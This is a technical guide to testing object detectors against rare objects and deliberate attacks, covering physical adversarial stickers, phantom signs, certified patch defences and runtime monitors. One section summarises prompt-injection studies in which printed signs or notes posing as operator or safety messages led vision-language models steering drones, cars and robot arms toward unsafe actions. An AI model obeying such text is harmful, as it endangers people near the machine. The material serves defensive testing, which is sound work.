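Suppose umbrellas appear in 10% of photographs, beaches in 5%, and both in 2%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.5%. The actual rate is four times that. Dividing log₂ 4, which is 2, by −log₂ 0.02, which is 5.64, gives an association score of 0.35. The scale runs from −1 for things that never appear together to 1 for things that always do. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

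The team applied this measure to 36,335 labelled objects in unaltered COCO photographs and divided them into five equal groups by strength of association. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the group with the weakest association than in the middle group. Surprisingly, they also missed 8% to 23% more in the group with the strongest association.

This check rules out editing as the only cause, but it compares different objects in different photographs. Objects in unusual places may also be smaller or belong to harder classes. Familiar scenes may be difficult for a different reason, such as the dozens of similar books that can be packed closely together in a photograph of a library, but the study did not test this. Swapping backgrounds avoids comparing different objects, but it introduces editing errors. Together, the two experiments make a fairly strong case that surroundings affect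 detection.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also tested the objection about edges by repeating the background experiment with five levels of blending, from plain copying to heavy smoothing and brightness adjustment. Detectors missed more objects on unsuitable backgrounds at all five levels, though the size of the effect varied.

#### Whether one object still makes another vanish

*ContextShift* does not add or copy objects, so it can't directly confirm that a new object can make a detector miss one elsewhere, which is the finding that matters most for a car. Its enlargement test gives some indirect evidence. The test enlarged one object per photograph without overlapping any labelled neighbour. Faster R-CNN then missed the enlarged object 7.1% less often, but its total misses rose by 2.7%, so it must have missed more of the other objects. The same happened with Deformable DETR and YOLO26, although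 their totals rose by less than 0.5%. Total misses fell slightly for D-FINE and RF-DETR.

In a similarly mild case from *MObI* (2025), an image generator replaced one object in a street scene with a new rendering of the same object, and the boxes that a combined camera and lidar detector drew around the untouched objects stayed almost identical. Interference between separate objects therefore seems to be a smaller problem than dependence on the background. But enlarging or redrawing an object changes the scene less than adding one does, so a builder should still test for interference.

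### Painting objects into street scenes

An image generator can add an object to a photograph without the hard edges that pasting leaves. The tester marks a patch of the photograph and describes an object, and the generator paints it in to match the surroundings. Mütze and colleagues did this with the 179 LostAndFound photographs on which they had tested open-vocabulary detectors. They made 20 versions of each photograph, each time replacing the real object with an invented one described by a random combination of dictionary words. After removing failed edits by hand, they had 3,539 images.

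| Detector and prompt | Real objects missed | Painted objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 14% | 16% |
| Grounding DINO, "object", "animal", "person" | 7% | 16% |
| Grounding DINO, "object on the street" | 9% | 26% |
| Faster R-CNN, no prompt | 79% | 38% |

Painted objects were harder than real ones for Grounding DINO but much easier for Faster R-CNN. The miss rate on painted objects is therefore a poor estimate of the miss rate on real ones, and comparing two detectors on painted objects may also be misleading.

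Some of the extra misses may be scoring errors. The team scored detections against the original object's box, which the painted object did not always fill, so even a well-placed detection could have too low an IoU. In a second set of edits, the painted objects were often so much smaller than the original box that the team lowered the required IoU to 0.1.

Mütze and colleagues made 2,000 copies of each of several street scenes and painted a random object at a random place on the road in each copy. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in certain parts of the picture. The clusters remained when every painted object was a robot, which suggests that position mattered more than the kind of object. The size of the objects may explain part of the clustering. In the LostAndFound scenes, every painted patch was 100 by 130 pixels at any distance from the camera, so a distant object would have been implausibly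 large.

The weak areas moved when the scene, prompt or detector changed, so a tester can't map them once and reuse the map. A test that places each object in only one position may miss them, so each object should appear at many positions, with its size adjusted for distance.

Painting can also give a known class a rare appearance. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (2026) describes a tool that alters part of an image and compares the detections before and after. In one test, painting cut-resistant gloves onto hands lowered the recall of the detector YOLOv10 by 0.27, and adding heavy sawdust lowered it by 0.39, while motion blur lowered it by only 0.01. A builder could use such a tool to decide which conditions to photograph first.

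An object painted separately into each frame of a video would flicker and could confuse a tracker. *AutoMT* (2025) instead edits one image and uses a video generator to produce the rest of the sequence. The whole clip is then artificial, so any change in an object's label between frames needs checking against real footage.

### Rules that replace a right answer

A test normally compares a detector's output with boxes that people have drawn, but drawing them for hundreds of thousands of edited images is too much work. *Metamorphic testing* instead checks whether the outputs before and after an edit relate as they should. For example, pasting a van onto an empty patch of road must not make the detector miss a cyclist it found nearer the camera in the original image. If it does, the test has found an inconsistency without anyone labelling the cyclist.

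Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, applied this rule to eight detectors, including services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Their software cut objects out of photographs to insert into other photographs. For each insertion, it chose the cutout most similar to the objects of the same class already in the scene, resized it to match them, and pasted it near an existing object without overlap. It then ignored the new object's box and compared all the others with those detected in the original photograph.

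Of 292,206 edited images, 38,345 (13.1%) broke the rule. The failure rate ranged from 10.5% to 15.6% across detectors. In the failures that Wang and Su checked by hand, the detector had missed an object or reported one that did not exist, and none involved a wrong label or a badly placed box.

The software favoured edits that were likely to cause errors, so the 13.1% does not estimate how often a new object disrupts recognition in ordinary scenes. It pasted objects close to others after a trial in which this caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 at random positions. When an edit caused a failure, it also tried other positions in the same photograph.

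This kind of rule compares the detector only with itself, so it can miss errors, such as a cyclist undetected in both images, and flag improvements, such as a false box that disappears after the edit. A tiny change in score can also look like a serious failure. If a pedestrian's score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the confidence threshold is 0.5, the pedestrian disappears from the output. Testers can use the saved low-scoring candidates to distinguish this from a case in which the detector no longer proposes any box for the pedestrian.

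Other edits need their own rules. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which concerns cars that share lidar data, also requires the system to detect an inserted object and stop reporting a deleted one. The table extends these rules to the edits in this section.

| Edit | What must stay the same | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an object in an empty place | Every other box and name | One new box with the right name |
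| Delete an object | Every other box and name | Its box disappears |
| Move an object | Its name and every other box | Its box moves with it |
| Copy an object | The original's box and name | Exactly one more box of that class |
| Replace the background | The object's box and name | Boxes on the old background disappear |

Each rule has to be true in the real world before a tester can use it. For instance, pasting a bicycle under a pedestrian should change that person's label to cyclist. Shadows, reflections and overlaps can also be valid reasons for the output to change.

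### Testing copies

Wang and Su came closest to testing copied objects on a large scale. Their software pasted objects into photographs that already contained similar, but not identical, ones. The test ignored the boxes for the pasted objects, so a detector could have missed all of them without the test recording an error. A search found no newer test that copies objects within a scene and counts the errors, so a builder will probably have to design one.

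Suppose a clinical robot must count instruments on a tray, and a photograph shows one pair of forceps. A tester can make four edited versions by adding one object to each: a copy of the forceps far from the original, a copy almost touching it, and a different instrument of the same size in each of those two positions. If the detector fails only with the nearby copy, the likeness between the two objects is probably the cause. If it also fails with the other instrument, crowding or the edit itself is a better explanation.

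The versions with a different instrument matter because extra objects can make detection harder even when they don't look alike. *Robust Onion* (2026) reports that open-vocabulary detectors became more sensitive to image noise when a picture contained more than three objects, and that the effect levelled off at around ten.

For each version, the tester should record whether the detector found the original and the copy and how many boxes it placed on each, because errors can cancel out in the total. Edited copies are more alike than real duplicates, since two real pairs of forceps never lie at exactly the same angle in the same light. Real duplicates of many objects are easy to obtain, and laying two pairs of forceps on a tray takes a few seconds, so the edited images are most useful for finding which spacings and positions to test physically.

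### Training on the failures

Engineers will want to add the images a model fails on to its training data. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26 several times, each time adding about 11,000 images with one kind of alteration. Missed detections on unaltered photographs fell by 9% to 22%, so the altered images had some use in training as well as testing.

The improvement carried over poorly to other alterations. Training with rotated objects raised the detector's accuracy on rotated objects from 59% to 82% of its normal level, but on swapped backgrounds it stayed at about 35%. The paper claims that training with swapped backgrounds improved the average over the four other alterations by 11.3 percentage points. That comparison is unfair because the original detector's average also included swapped backgrounds, the hardest alteration. When both averages cover the same four alterations, the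 gain is less than one point.

Wang and Su also had mixed results. Retraining a detector with 900 images it had failed on raised its mean average precision from 9.3 to 10.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, while adding 900 edited images that were not selected for failures lowered the score to 8.6. They measured this on only 100 photographs, so chance may explain much of the difference.

A builder should check the retrained detector on at least one kind of alteration and a set of real rare objects, both left out of the training data.

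## Testing against deliberate deception

An edge-case test puts a rare object in front of the detector and records what happens. In an *adversarial test*, the tester searches for a change that makes the detector fail, using the result of each attempt to choose the next. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) compares a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials of the second system have just under a 0.1% chance of producing the failure, but a search may find it.

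The two tests measure different things:

edge-case test = average error over scenes

adversarial test = average, over scenes, of the largest error that any permitted change can cause

Testers can rarely calculate the largest error exactly, so they report the largest one they found, and a better search might find a larger one. The result also doesn't show how often the machine will fail in ordinary use.

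Searching for inputs that deceive a recognition system can reveal weaknesses that an unlucky pattern of light or dirt might trigger. The search is therefore useful even for a machine with no attackers nearby, such as a Mars rover. Carlini and colleagues note that people may also have little financial motive to make self-driving cars fail.

### Stating the limits of the attack

A useful test needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, what they can touch and what they know. Without limits, an attacker could defeat any camera by covering the lens. For a car, the threat model might be that the attacker wants to hide a stop sign, can put flat stickers on up to a tenth of the sign's surface, can't touch the car, and knows how the detector works.

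*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model for drones and cars controlled by a vision-language model (VLM). The attacker can place a printed sign in view of the camera but can't touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker knows the machine's task and standing instructions and can test signs on the same VLM beforehand, but can't see the model's internal numbers.

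In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, whereas in a *black-box* attack the attacker cannot see inside it. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker also knows how any defence works, because designs leak. A defence may depend on a secret only if the builder can easily replace the secret and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A system that withstands the best white-box attack will also withstand black-box attacks within the same limits, but one that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against a white-box attack.

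### Hiding, renaming and inventing objects

An attacker can try to make the detector miss an object, mislabel it, or report one that isn't there. The ranked list of errors shows which aim matters most, such as hiding a pedestrian from a car or adding a false pair to a robot's count of forceps.

In the best-known early attack, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the sign the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving vehicle. But a classifier only labels an image, whereas a car's detector must also find the sign in a street. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) appeared in reply the same year, but attacks on detectors soon followed. *Fooling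 a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

Projected or displayed images can make a recognition system detect objects that aren't there. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested two commercial driver-assistance systems, a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, with flat images. A stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds in a digital billboard advertisement made the Tesla stop in the middle of the road. The same weakness makes ordinary posters a problem.

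An image shown for 125 milliseconds lasts about four frames at 30 frames per second, so a car that waited for ten matching frames would have ignored the sign. But it would also have reacted a third of a second late to real objects, and an attacker could show the image for longer. The January 2020 version of *Phantom of the ADAS* instead proposes checking an object's context, surface and reflected light. This check scored 0.99 at separating phantoms from real objects, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

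### Why a fooled model may not mean a fooled car

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four cars of model year 2023 or 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They used three methods for hiding signs, including a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method adapted for detectors. They designed the stickers using two publicly available detectors because the cars' own software was secret, then drove each car past the altered signs.

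Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack and target. Wang and colleagues tried each combination three times. Two combinations, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for these attacks on models they had not been designed for.

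Wang and colleagues think one reason is that many cars remember signs. Three of the four cars still remembered a sign 60 seconds after it had disappeared, even if they had seen it for only one second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. A false sign has to work only once. If an attack has probability x of working in each of m independent periods, then:

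chance of hiding a sign = x^m

chance of creating a sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of creating one. Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements on ordinary detectors. They estimated that three hiding attacks that worked in 47.5% to 87.1% of frames would defeat a system with memory only 5.2% to 45.1% of the time. These estimates are probably somewhat low, because success in one period makes success in the next more likely.

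Memory alone doesn't explain the road results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the attacks fooled had it. The difference between the public detectors and the cars' own software may matter more. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, although their formulas suggest that creating a false sign would be easier.

Other parts of a vehicle can also compensate for detection errors. A tracker can keep following an object through frames in which the detector misses it, and the planner may brake in response to other information. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection sometimes had no effect on the full driving system. Distance and lighting also change as a car moves. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*,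 Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed printed patterns designed to hide people from detectors and found that the patterns worked less well from further away and in brighter light.

Systems that plan directly from camera images may have fewer such safeguards. In *Off the Rails* (2026), one such planner came dangerously close to a collision in 4.9% of cases without a simulated printed pattern and in 22.8% with it. The test used a driving benchmark rather than a real car, but it shows that an attack can affect the planned path as well as the box drawn around a detected object. Builders should therefore test the complete machine in a setup where its responses change what the camera records next. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform for doing this with simulators, hardware and real vehicles.

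### Robots that obey what they read

A VLM can read a sign correctly and still do the wrong thing because it treats the words as an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. A test that checks only bounding boxes and class names would not reveal it.

Burbano and colleagues used a search program to choose the wording and appearance of signs, then tested them on two vision-language models (VLMs). The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows give results for images that were not used to design the signs.

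| Task and attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone: choose an unsafe roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone: follow the wrong car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car: take the wrong driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car: drive at an obstacle with a sign on it | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
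| Small robot car: drive at an obstacle with a sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign show that InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer anyway. In the driving task, the sign added only about 18 percentage points to its error rate. GPT-4o made fewer errors without a sign but was easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. In one of the robot-car tests, its output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by an instruction to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

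The results for the small robot car come from photographs its camera took. In a separate simulation of a complete landing, the drone selected the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with the sign and in none of the runs without it.

An attacker can mislead a VLM with a printed note, without using a search program. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put such notes on a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables. Each VLM saw a photograph and wrote a plan, but the arm didn't move. Qwen3-VL-32B chose the attacker's action in 5.0% of trials, compared with 27.0% for GPT-4o and 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A harmless greeting had no effect, and notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from the system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending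 on the command.

Each model was tested in 1,800 attack trials, but these were 180 combinations of note, scene and command, each repeated ten times, so the evidence is closer to 180 encounters than to 1,800. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, giving the robot clearer instructions is not a reliable remedy. Gemini's failure rate rose from 21.3% with the simplest command to 41.2% when the command spelled out the full sorting rule, partly because some notes could then replace that rule.

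Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o to 6.7%, and asking it to check its plan in a separate query reduced them to 4.1%. Software that covered all text in the image stopped every attack, but a clinical robot may have to read medicine labels, which this software would hide. The team didn't test notes designed to get around these defences.

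Some studies feed the hostile text directly to the model without using a camera. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) does this. Its attack success rates are an upper bound because a real robot would sometimes misread the sign.

### Testing with knowledge of the defence

Suppose a builder adds software that smooths out busy textures, because the printed patterns that fool the detector usually have them. The old patterns stop working, but an attacker who knows about the software can look for a smoother one, so the builder has to look for one too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one that a tester builds after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it and staying within the threat model. The tester has to build a new adaptive attack each time the defence changes.

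Testing a defence against deliberate deception is hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated. A builder should therefore give the job to people who did not design the defence and allow them time to study it.

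Zheng and colleagues compared defences for pedestrian detectors using 94 kinds of *adversarial patch*, a printed pattern that a search program has tuned to mislead a model. Across 11 detectors, patches designed to hide people reduced average precision for people to 30.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The best defence raised this to 76.5 on average, but only to 55.8 for the worst combination of patch and detector. Those patches were designed to fool only the detectors. When the team designed attacks to fool the defences too, the attacks could substantially bypass them.

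One defence located patches most accurately, but another best restored the detection of people. A supplier's figure for how accurately a defence finds patches is therefore a poor substitute for the number of pedestrians the detector still finds. Speed also matters, as one of the stronger defences took about 30 seconds per image.

Testers should also count an image as vulnerable if any of the attacks succeeds on it, rather than average the attacks' success rates. If one attack fools the detector on 30% of images and another fools it on a different 30%, the average is 30%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image succeeds on 60%.

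### Certified defences against patches

A *certified defence* comes with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can change a correct answer on a given image. The proof covers even attacks within those limits that nobody has invented yet, so the defence doesn't have to be revised each time attackers adapt to it.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) presents such a defence for image classifiers. It uses a set of blank masks, positioned so that at least one completely covers any patch up to a chosen size:

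1. The software covers the image with each mask in turn and classifies every copy. If all the copies get the same name, it accepts that name.
2. If some copies disagree with the majority, one of them may be the copy whose mask has covered the patch. The software adds every possible second mask to each disagreeing copy.
3. If a disagreeing copy keeps its name under every second mask, the software accepts that name. Otherwise it keeps the majority's name.

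If the classifier labels the original image correctly under every pair of masks, no single patch within the size limit can make this procedure give a wrong answer. The share of test images that pass this check is the *certified accuracy*. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes this measure as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on images without a patch.

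Clean accuracy and certified accuracy can differ widely. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. For traffic signs, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original method certified only 1.7% of images with one classifier and 4.8% with another. Training the classifiers on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

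The larger drawback may be computing time. Certifying each traffic-sign image took 666 passes through the classifier, to try 36 masks singly and in pairs. Even an image that gets the same label under every mask needs 36 passes instead of one.

Scenes with several objects are harder to certify. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to models that list every class in an image. It keeps about 94% of the undefended model's average precision on clean images, but its certified average precision is only 44.9%. For detectors, *ObjectSeeker* (2022) reports a certified recall of 68.0% on a standard photo collection, which is the share of objects that no square patch covering 1% of the image and lying far from the object could hide. Its performance on clean images is close to that of an ordinary detector.

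That guarantee doesn't cover patches on the object itself, larger patches or invented objects. In a 640-by-640-pixel frame, 1% is a square 64 pixels wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sticker 30 centimetres wide exceeds that size when it is closer than about 4.7 metres. Builders should therefore convert the limit into real sizes and distances before relying on the certificate. Zheng and colleagues add that certified defences depend on the assumed number and size of patches, so a second sticker may invalidate the guarantee.

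### Interpreting the result

A successful attack proves that the system can fail within the threat model, but it doesn't give the probability of that failure in normal operation. A builder should therefore not add the attack's success rate to the miss rate from edge-case tests. Engineers should next repeat the attack on the complete machine to see whether it causes one of the harms on the ranked list. If it does, they need to change the design or restrict where the machine operates, and then attack the new version. Blocking only the pattern that succeeded leaves the underlying weakness in place.

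A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the developer wants to know that no permitted attack works and has tried only some of them. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) recommends finding out why an attack failed, since a small modification may be enough to make the attack work. Testers can also check that the attack works on other models. Wang and colleagues first confirmed that their copies of the three attacks succeeded 60.5% to 98.7% of the time on the models the attacks were designed for, so faulty copies are an unlikely explanation for the failures on the cars.

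The number of attempts also matters. If an attack fails in all of three independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 63%, because an attack that works 63% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing three times in a row (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05). Wang and colleagues argue that more attempts would probably have given the same result, but they drove at only 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. A developer with the same results could claim that these stickers usually failed against these cars in those conditions, but not that the cars are safe from attacks that hide signs.

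## Choosing a runtime monitor for unfamiliar objects

Testing cannot cover every object a machine will encounter, so many designs add a runtime monitor. Monitors differ mainly in the evidence they use, which limits the errors they can catch. A monitor that checks the detector's boxes may flag a mattress labelled "car", but it will miss the mattress if the detector draws no box around it.

| Monitor | Evidence it uses | Catches a wrong name on an unfamiliar object | Catches an unfamiliar object without a box | Catches merged or repeated copies |
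|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity score for each box | The detector's own scores or features | Often | No | No |
| Detector with an "unknown" class | The image, after extra training | Often | Often | No |
| Pixel-level anomaly map | Every pixel of the image | Often | Often | No |
| Second model that checks each name | The image and the detector's class names | Usually | No | No |
| Failure predictor | The detector's features and a second model's summary of the image | No | Only for the classes in its training | Possibly some merges |

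### Scoring how familiar each box looks

The simplest monitors calculate one number per box from values that the detector already computes, and raise an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. Two of them use the raw class scores z_1 to z_K. *Maximum softmax probability* is the largest of the softmax percentages:

maximum softmax probability = largest p_k

For many detectors this is just the confidence score again, so it is as overconfident as the detector. The *energy score* keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

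energy = −ln(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

A familiar object usually has at least one high raw score, which makes the energy strongly negative. An energy near or above zero suggests an unfamiliar object.

Two other scores use the box's features, the list of numbers z from which the detector works out the class. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far these features lie from the average μ_k of a known class, relative to how much they normally vary:

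distance² = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides the difference in each feature by that feature's usual spread before combining the results. The monitor calculates the distance to every known class and keeps the smallest.

*Nearest-neighbour distance* avoids averages. The monitor stores the features of many training objects and measures the straight-line distance from the new box to the k-th closest one:

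distance = length of (z − k-th closest stored example)

Suppose a detector has only two features, and the four cars in its training data have the values (8, 3.5), (8, 4.5), (12, 3.5) and (12, 4.5). Their average is (10, 4), with a spread of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second. The table uses k = 2 and gives invented values for three objects that the detector labels "car".

| Object | Raw scores for car, person, cyclist | Maximum softmax | Energy | Features | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
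|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 6, 1, 0 | 99% | −6.0 | (12, 4) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mattress | 4, 1, 0 | 94% | −4.1 | (10, 6) | 4 | 2.5 |
| Pushchair | 0, −3, −4 | 94% | −0.1 | (10, 4) | 0 | 2.1 |

The softmax score barely separates the car from the other two objects. The energy score separates the pushchair clearly, but the mattress less so. Mahalanobis distance picks out the mattress but scores the pushchair as a perfect car, because the pushchair's features equal the average of the four cars, although no car lies near that average. Nearest-neighbour distance picks out both objects here, but real detectors have hundreds or thousands of features, and the ranking of these methods can change.

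*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compares all four scores on the same boxes from Faster R-CNN. The table shows the share of unlisted objects accepted as known using each score, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known objects (FPR95). The first figure in each cell is for unlisted objects from COCO photographs, and the second is for those from another collection, OpenImages.

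| Score | Detector trained on general photographs | Detector trained on street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72%, 75% | 81%, 79% |
| Energy | 57%, 60% | 60%, 56% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97%, 98% | 57%, 59% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 60%, 61% | 43%, 39% |
| Lee and colleagues' score | 44%, 29% | 24%, 14% |

On the general photographs, Mahalanobis distance was no better than accepting boxes at random, which would give 95%. The best score in the table also uses Mahalanobis distance, but Lee and colleagues took the features from an earlier layer, before the part of the network that only finds and names the known classes. They also ranked each box only against known objects with boxes of similar size, and treated boxes that touch the edge of the image separately. The choice of features and the comparison group therefore seem to matter more than the formula.

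The comparison group also affects which known objects trigger false alarms. With one threshold for all boxes in the street scenes, the share of known objects that triggered an alarm ranged from almost zero to 37%, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. Comparing each box only with similar boxes kept the share between 3% and 6%. In examples from the general photographs, the single threshold rejected a small aeroplane but accepted large boxes on zebras and a pizza. In a car, such a monitor might reject distant vehicles and accept a mislabelled obstacle directly ahead. Even the method that compares similar boxes accepted a zebra that the detector had labelled a horse.

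### Objects that never got a box

All of these scores apply only to objects the detector has put a box around. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) took an ordinary detector trained on street scenes and tested it on RoadObstacle, a set of street photographs with 557 labelled obstacles. They counted any well-placed box as correct, whatever its class name, and the detector found 142 obstacles. Even a perfect familiarity score could not have flagged the other 415, because they had no boxes to score.

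VOS, a well-known method, generates artificial unfamiliar features to train a detector to score its own boxes. In testing, it found 16 of the 557 obstacles. The training affects how the detector classifies a box but does not teach it to draw new ones.

A detector that draws boxes more freely creates a different problem, because many of its boxes match no unusual object. On RoadAnomaly, a set of 731 unusual objects in web photographs, the ordinary detector covered 61% of the objects but also returned 6,772 boxes that matched none of them. A monitor would have to sort through about 15 unmatched boxes for every useful one.

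### Giving the detector an "unknown" class

A planner can avoid an object without knowing its name, as long as it receives a box around the object. Some detectors therefore have an extra output for unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues built such an output from the combined score that had separated unknown objects from background in their 890 photographs. They call it *objectness*, because it estimates the chance that a box contains an object of any kind. The detector keeps the class name of a box with high class confidence, labels a box "unknown" if it has low confidence but high objectness, and discards the rest.

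It is difficult for a detector to do well on both known and unknown objects. Of the four earlier designs in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, CAT had the best precision on known objects but found only 9.6% of the unknown ones. PROB found 37.6%, close to the 39.2% found by their own method, but its highest-ranked boxes left out clearly visible cars in their example street scenes. A builder should therefore ask the supplier for a detector's precision on known objects before accepting its recall figure for unknown ones.

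#### Training on invented objects

Ilyas and colleagues taught a detector the extra class with artificial examples, a method known as *outlier exposure*:

1. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, which gave a list of 90 kinds.
2. An image generator painted these objects into street photographs, either in place of a known object or on empty road.
3. Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector, checked each edit and tightened its box. If the generator had painted another car instead of a penguin, the software restored the original car. If nothing recognisable had appeared, it deleted the box.
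4. They trained the detector on its usual classes and one extra class for all the painted objects.

The main training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 painted objects. A detector trained on it found 474 of the 557 obstacles (85%), while the ordinary detector found 142. It also returned 471 boxes that matched no labelled obstacle, so about half of its "unknown" boxes would have been false alarms. On RoadAnomaly, it found 57% of the objects, slightly fewer than the ordinary detector, but it returned only 1,222 unmatched boxes, compared with the ordinary detector's 6,772.

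The benefit of training on the list of 90 kinds of object extends to objects that aren't on it. Twenty of the listed kinds appeared in the test photographs, but when the team removed them and retrained, the average precision of one design fell by at most 1.5 points. A second design, based on Grounding DINO, lost 3.6 points on one set of obstacles, but it lost 4.1 points when the team instead removed 20 kinds that appeared in none of the tests. The loss therefore probably came from having less variety in the training data, rather than from removing the objects used in the tests.

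Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weaker results on RoadAnomaly partly to scenes with dense groups, such as a flock of sheep, because their training images had at most three painted objects each. A builder who expects unusual objects to appear in groups should paint groups into the training images.

Adding the extra class lowered mean average precision on known objects by about 2 points. Rare classes lost more, with bicycles falling from 35.8 to 32.3. Using only a quarter of the edited images kept most of the benefit and lowered the overall average by just 0.4 points. For a car or rover that must avoid objects it can't identify, this is the most useful approach in the table of monitors, provided the builder checks that it doesn't make detection of vulnerable road users worse.

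### Pixel-level anomaly maps

An *anomaly map* scores every pixel by how unfamiliar it looks. It usually comes from a *segmentation* model, which assigns each pixel a class such as road, car or sky, instead of drawing boxes around objects as a detector does. If the model is uncertain about a patch of pixels in the middle of the lane, that patch appears bright on the map. Ilyas and colleagues note that because every pixel gets a class, an unfamiliar object always gets some prediction, whereas a detector may miss it without any warning.

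Turning patches into objects is difficult because shadows and the edges between classes can also look unfamiliar, and one patch can cover two objects. UGainS, a method that groups uncertain pixels into separate objects, had an average precision of 8.1 out of 100 on RoadObstacle, while the detectors trained on painted objects scored between 48.8 and 57.6. This test requires a well-fitting outline for each object, which a machine may not need. A rover that only has to know whether the ground ahead looks like ordinary sand could use the map of uncertain pixels directly, but a robot counting instruments would need to separate the objects first.

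### Teaching the detector to ignore unfamiliar objects

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, also trained detectors on unfamiliar objects, but with the opposite target. They collected about 2,000 photographs of objects that resemble the known classes without belonging to them. They then continued training the detector on these photographs and its original images, with every look-alike object marked as background. The classification part of the training minimises this sum:

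loss = loss on original images + λ × loss on look-alike images

The number λ sets how heavily a box on a look-alike counts as an error. The table shows how many boxes a YOLOv10 detector, trained on BDD100K street scenes, placed on two sets of 1,000 photographs without known objects.

| Version | Photographs of similar objects | Photographs of very different objects or empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
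| Original detector | 701 | 666 |
| Original with a nearest-neighbour filter | 363 | 371 |
| After the extra training | 133 | 85 |
| After the extra training, with the filter | 80 | 47 |

The paper's headline 91% reduction in false labels requires both the extra training and the filter. The training alone removed 84% of the false labels and lowered mean average precision on known objects by about one point. It also worked on other detector designs. On similar objects, it removed 85% of the false labels from Faster R-CNN and 69% from RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector.

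#### When the ignored object is an obstacle

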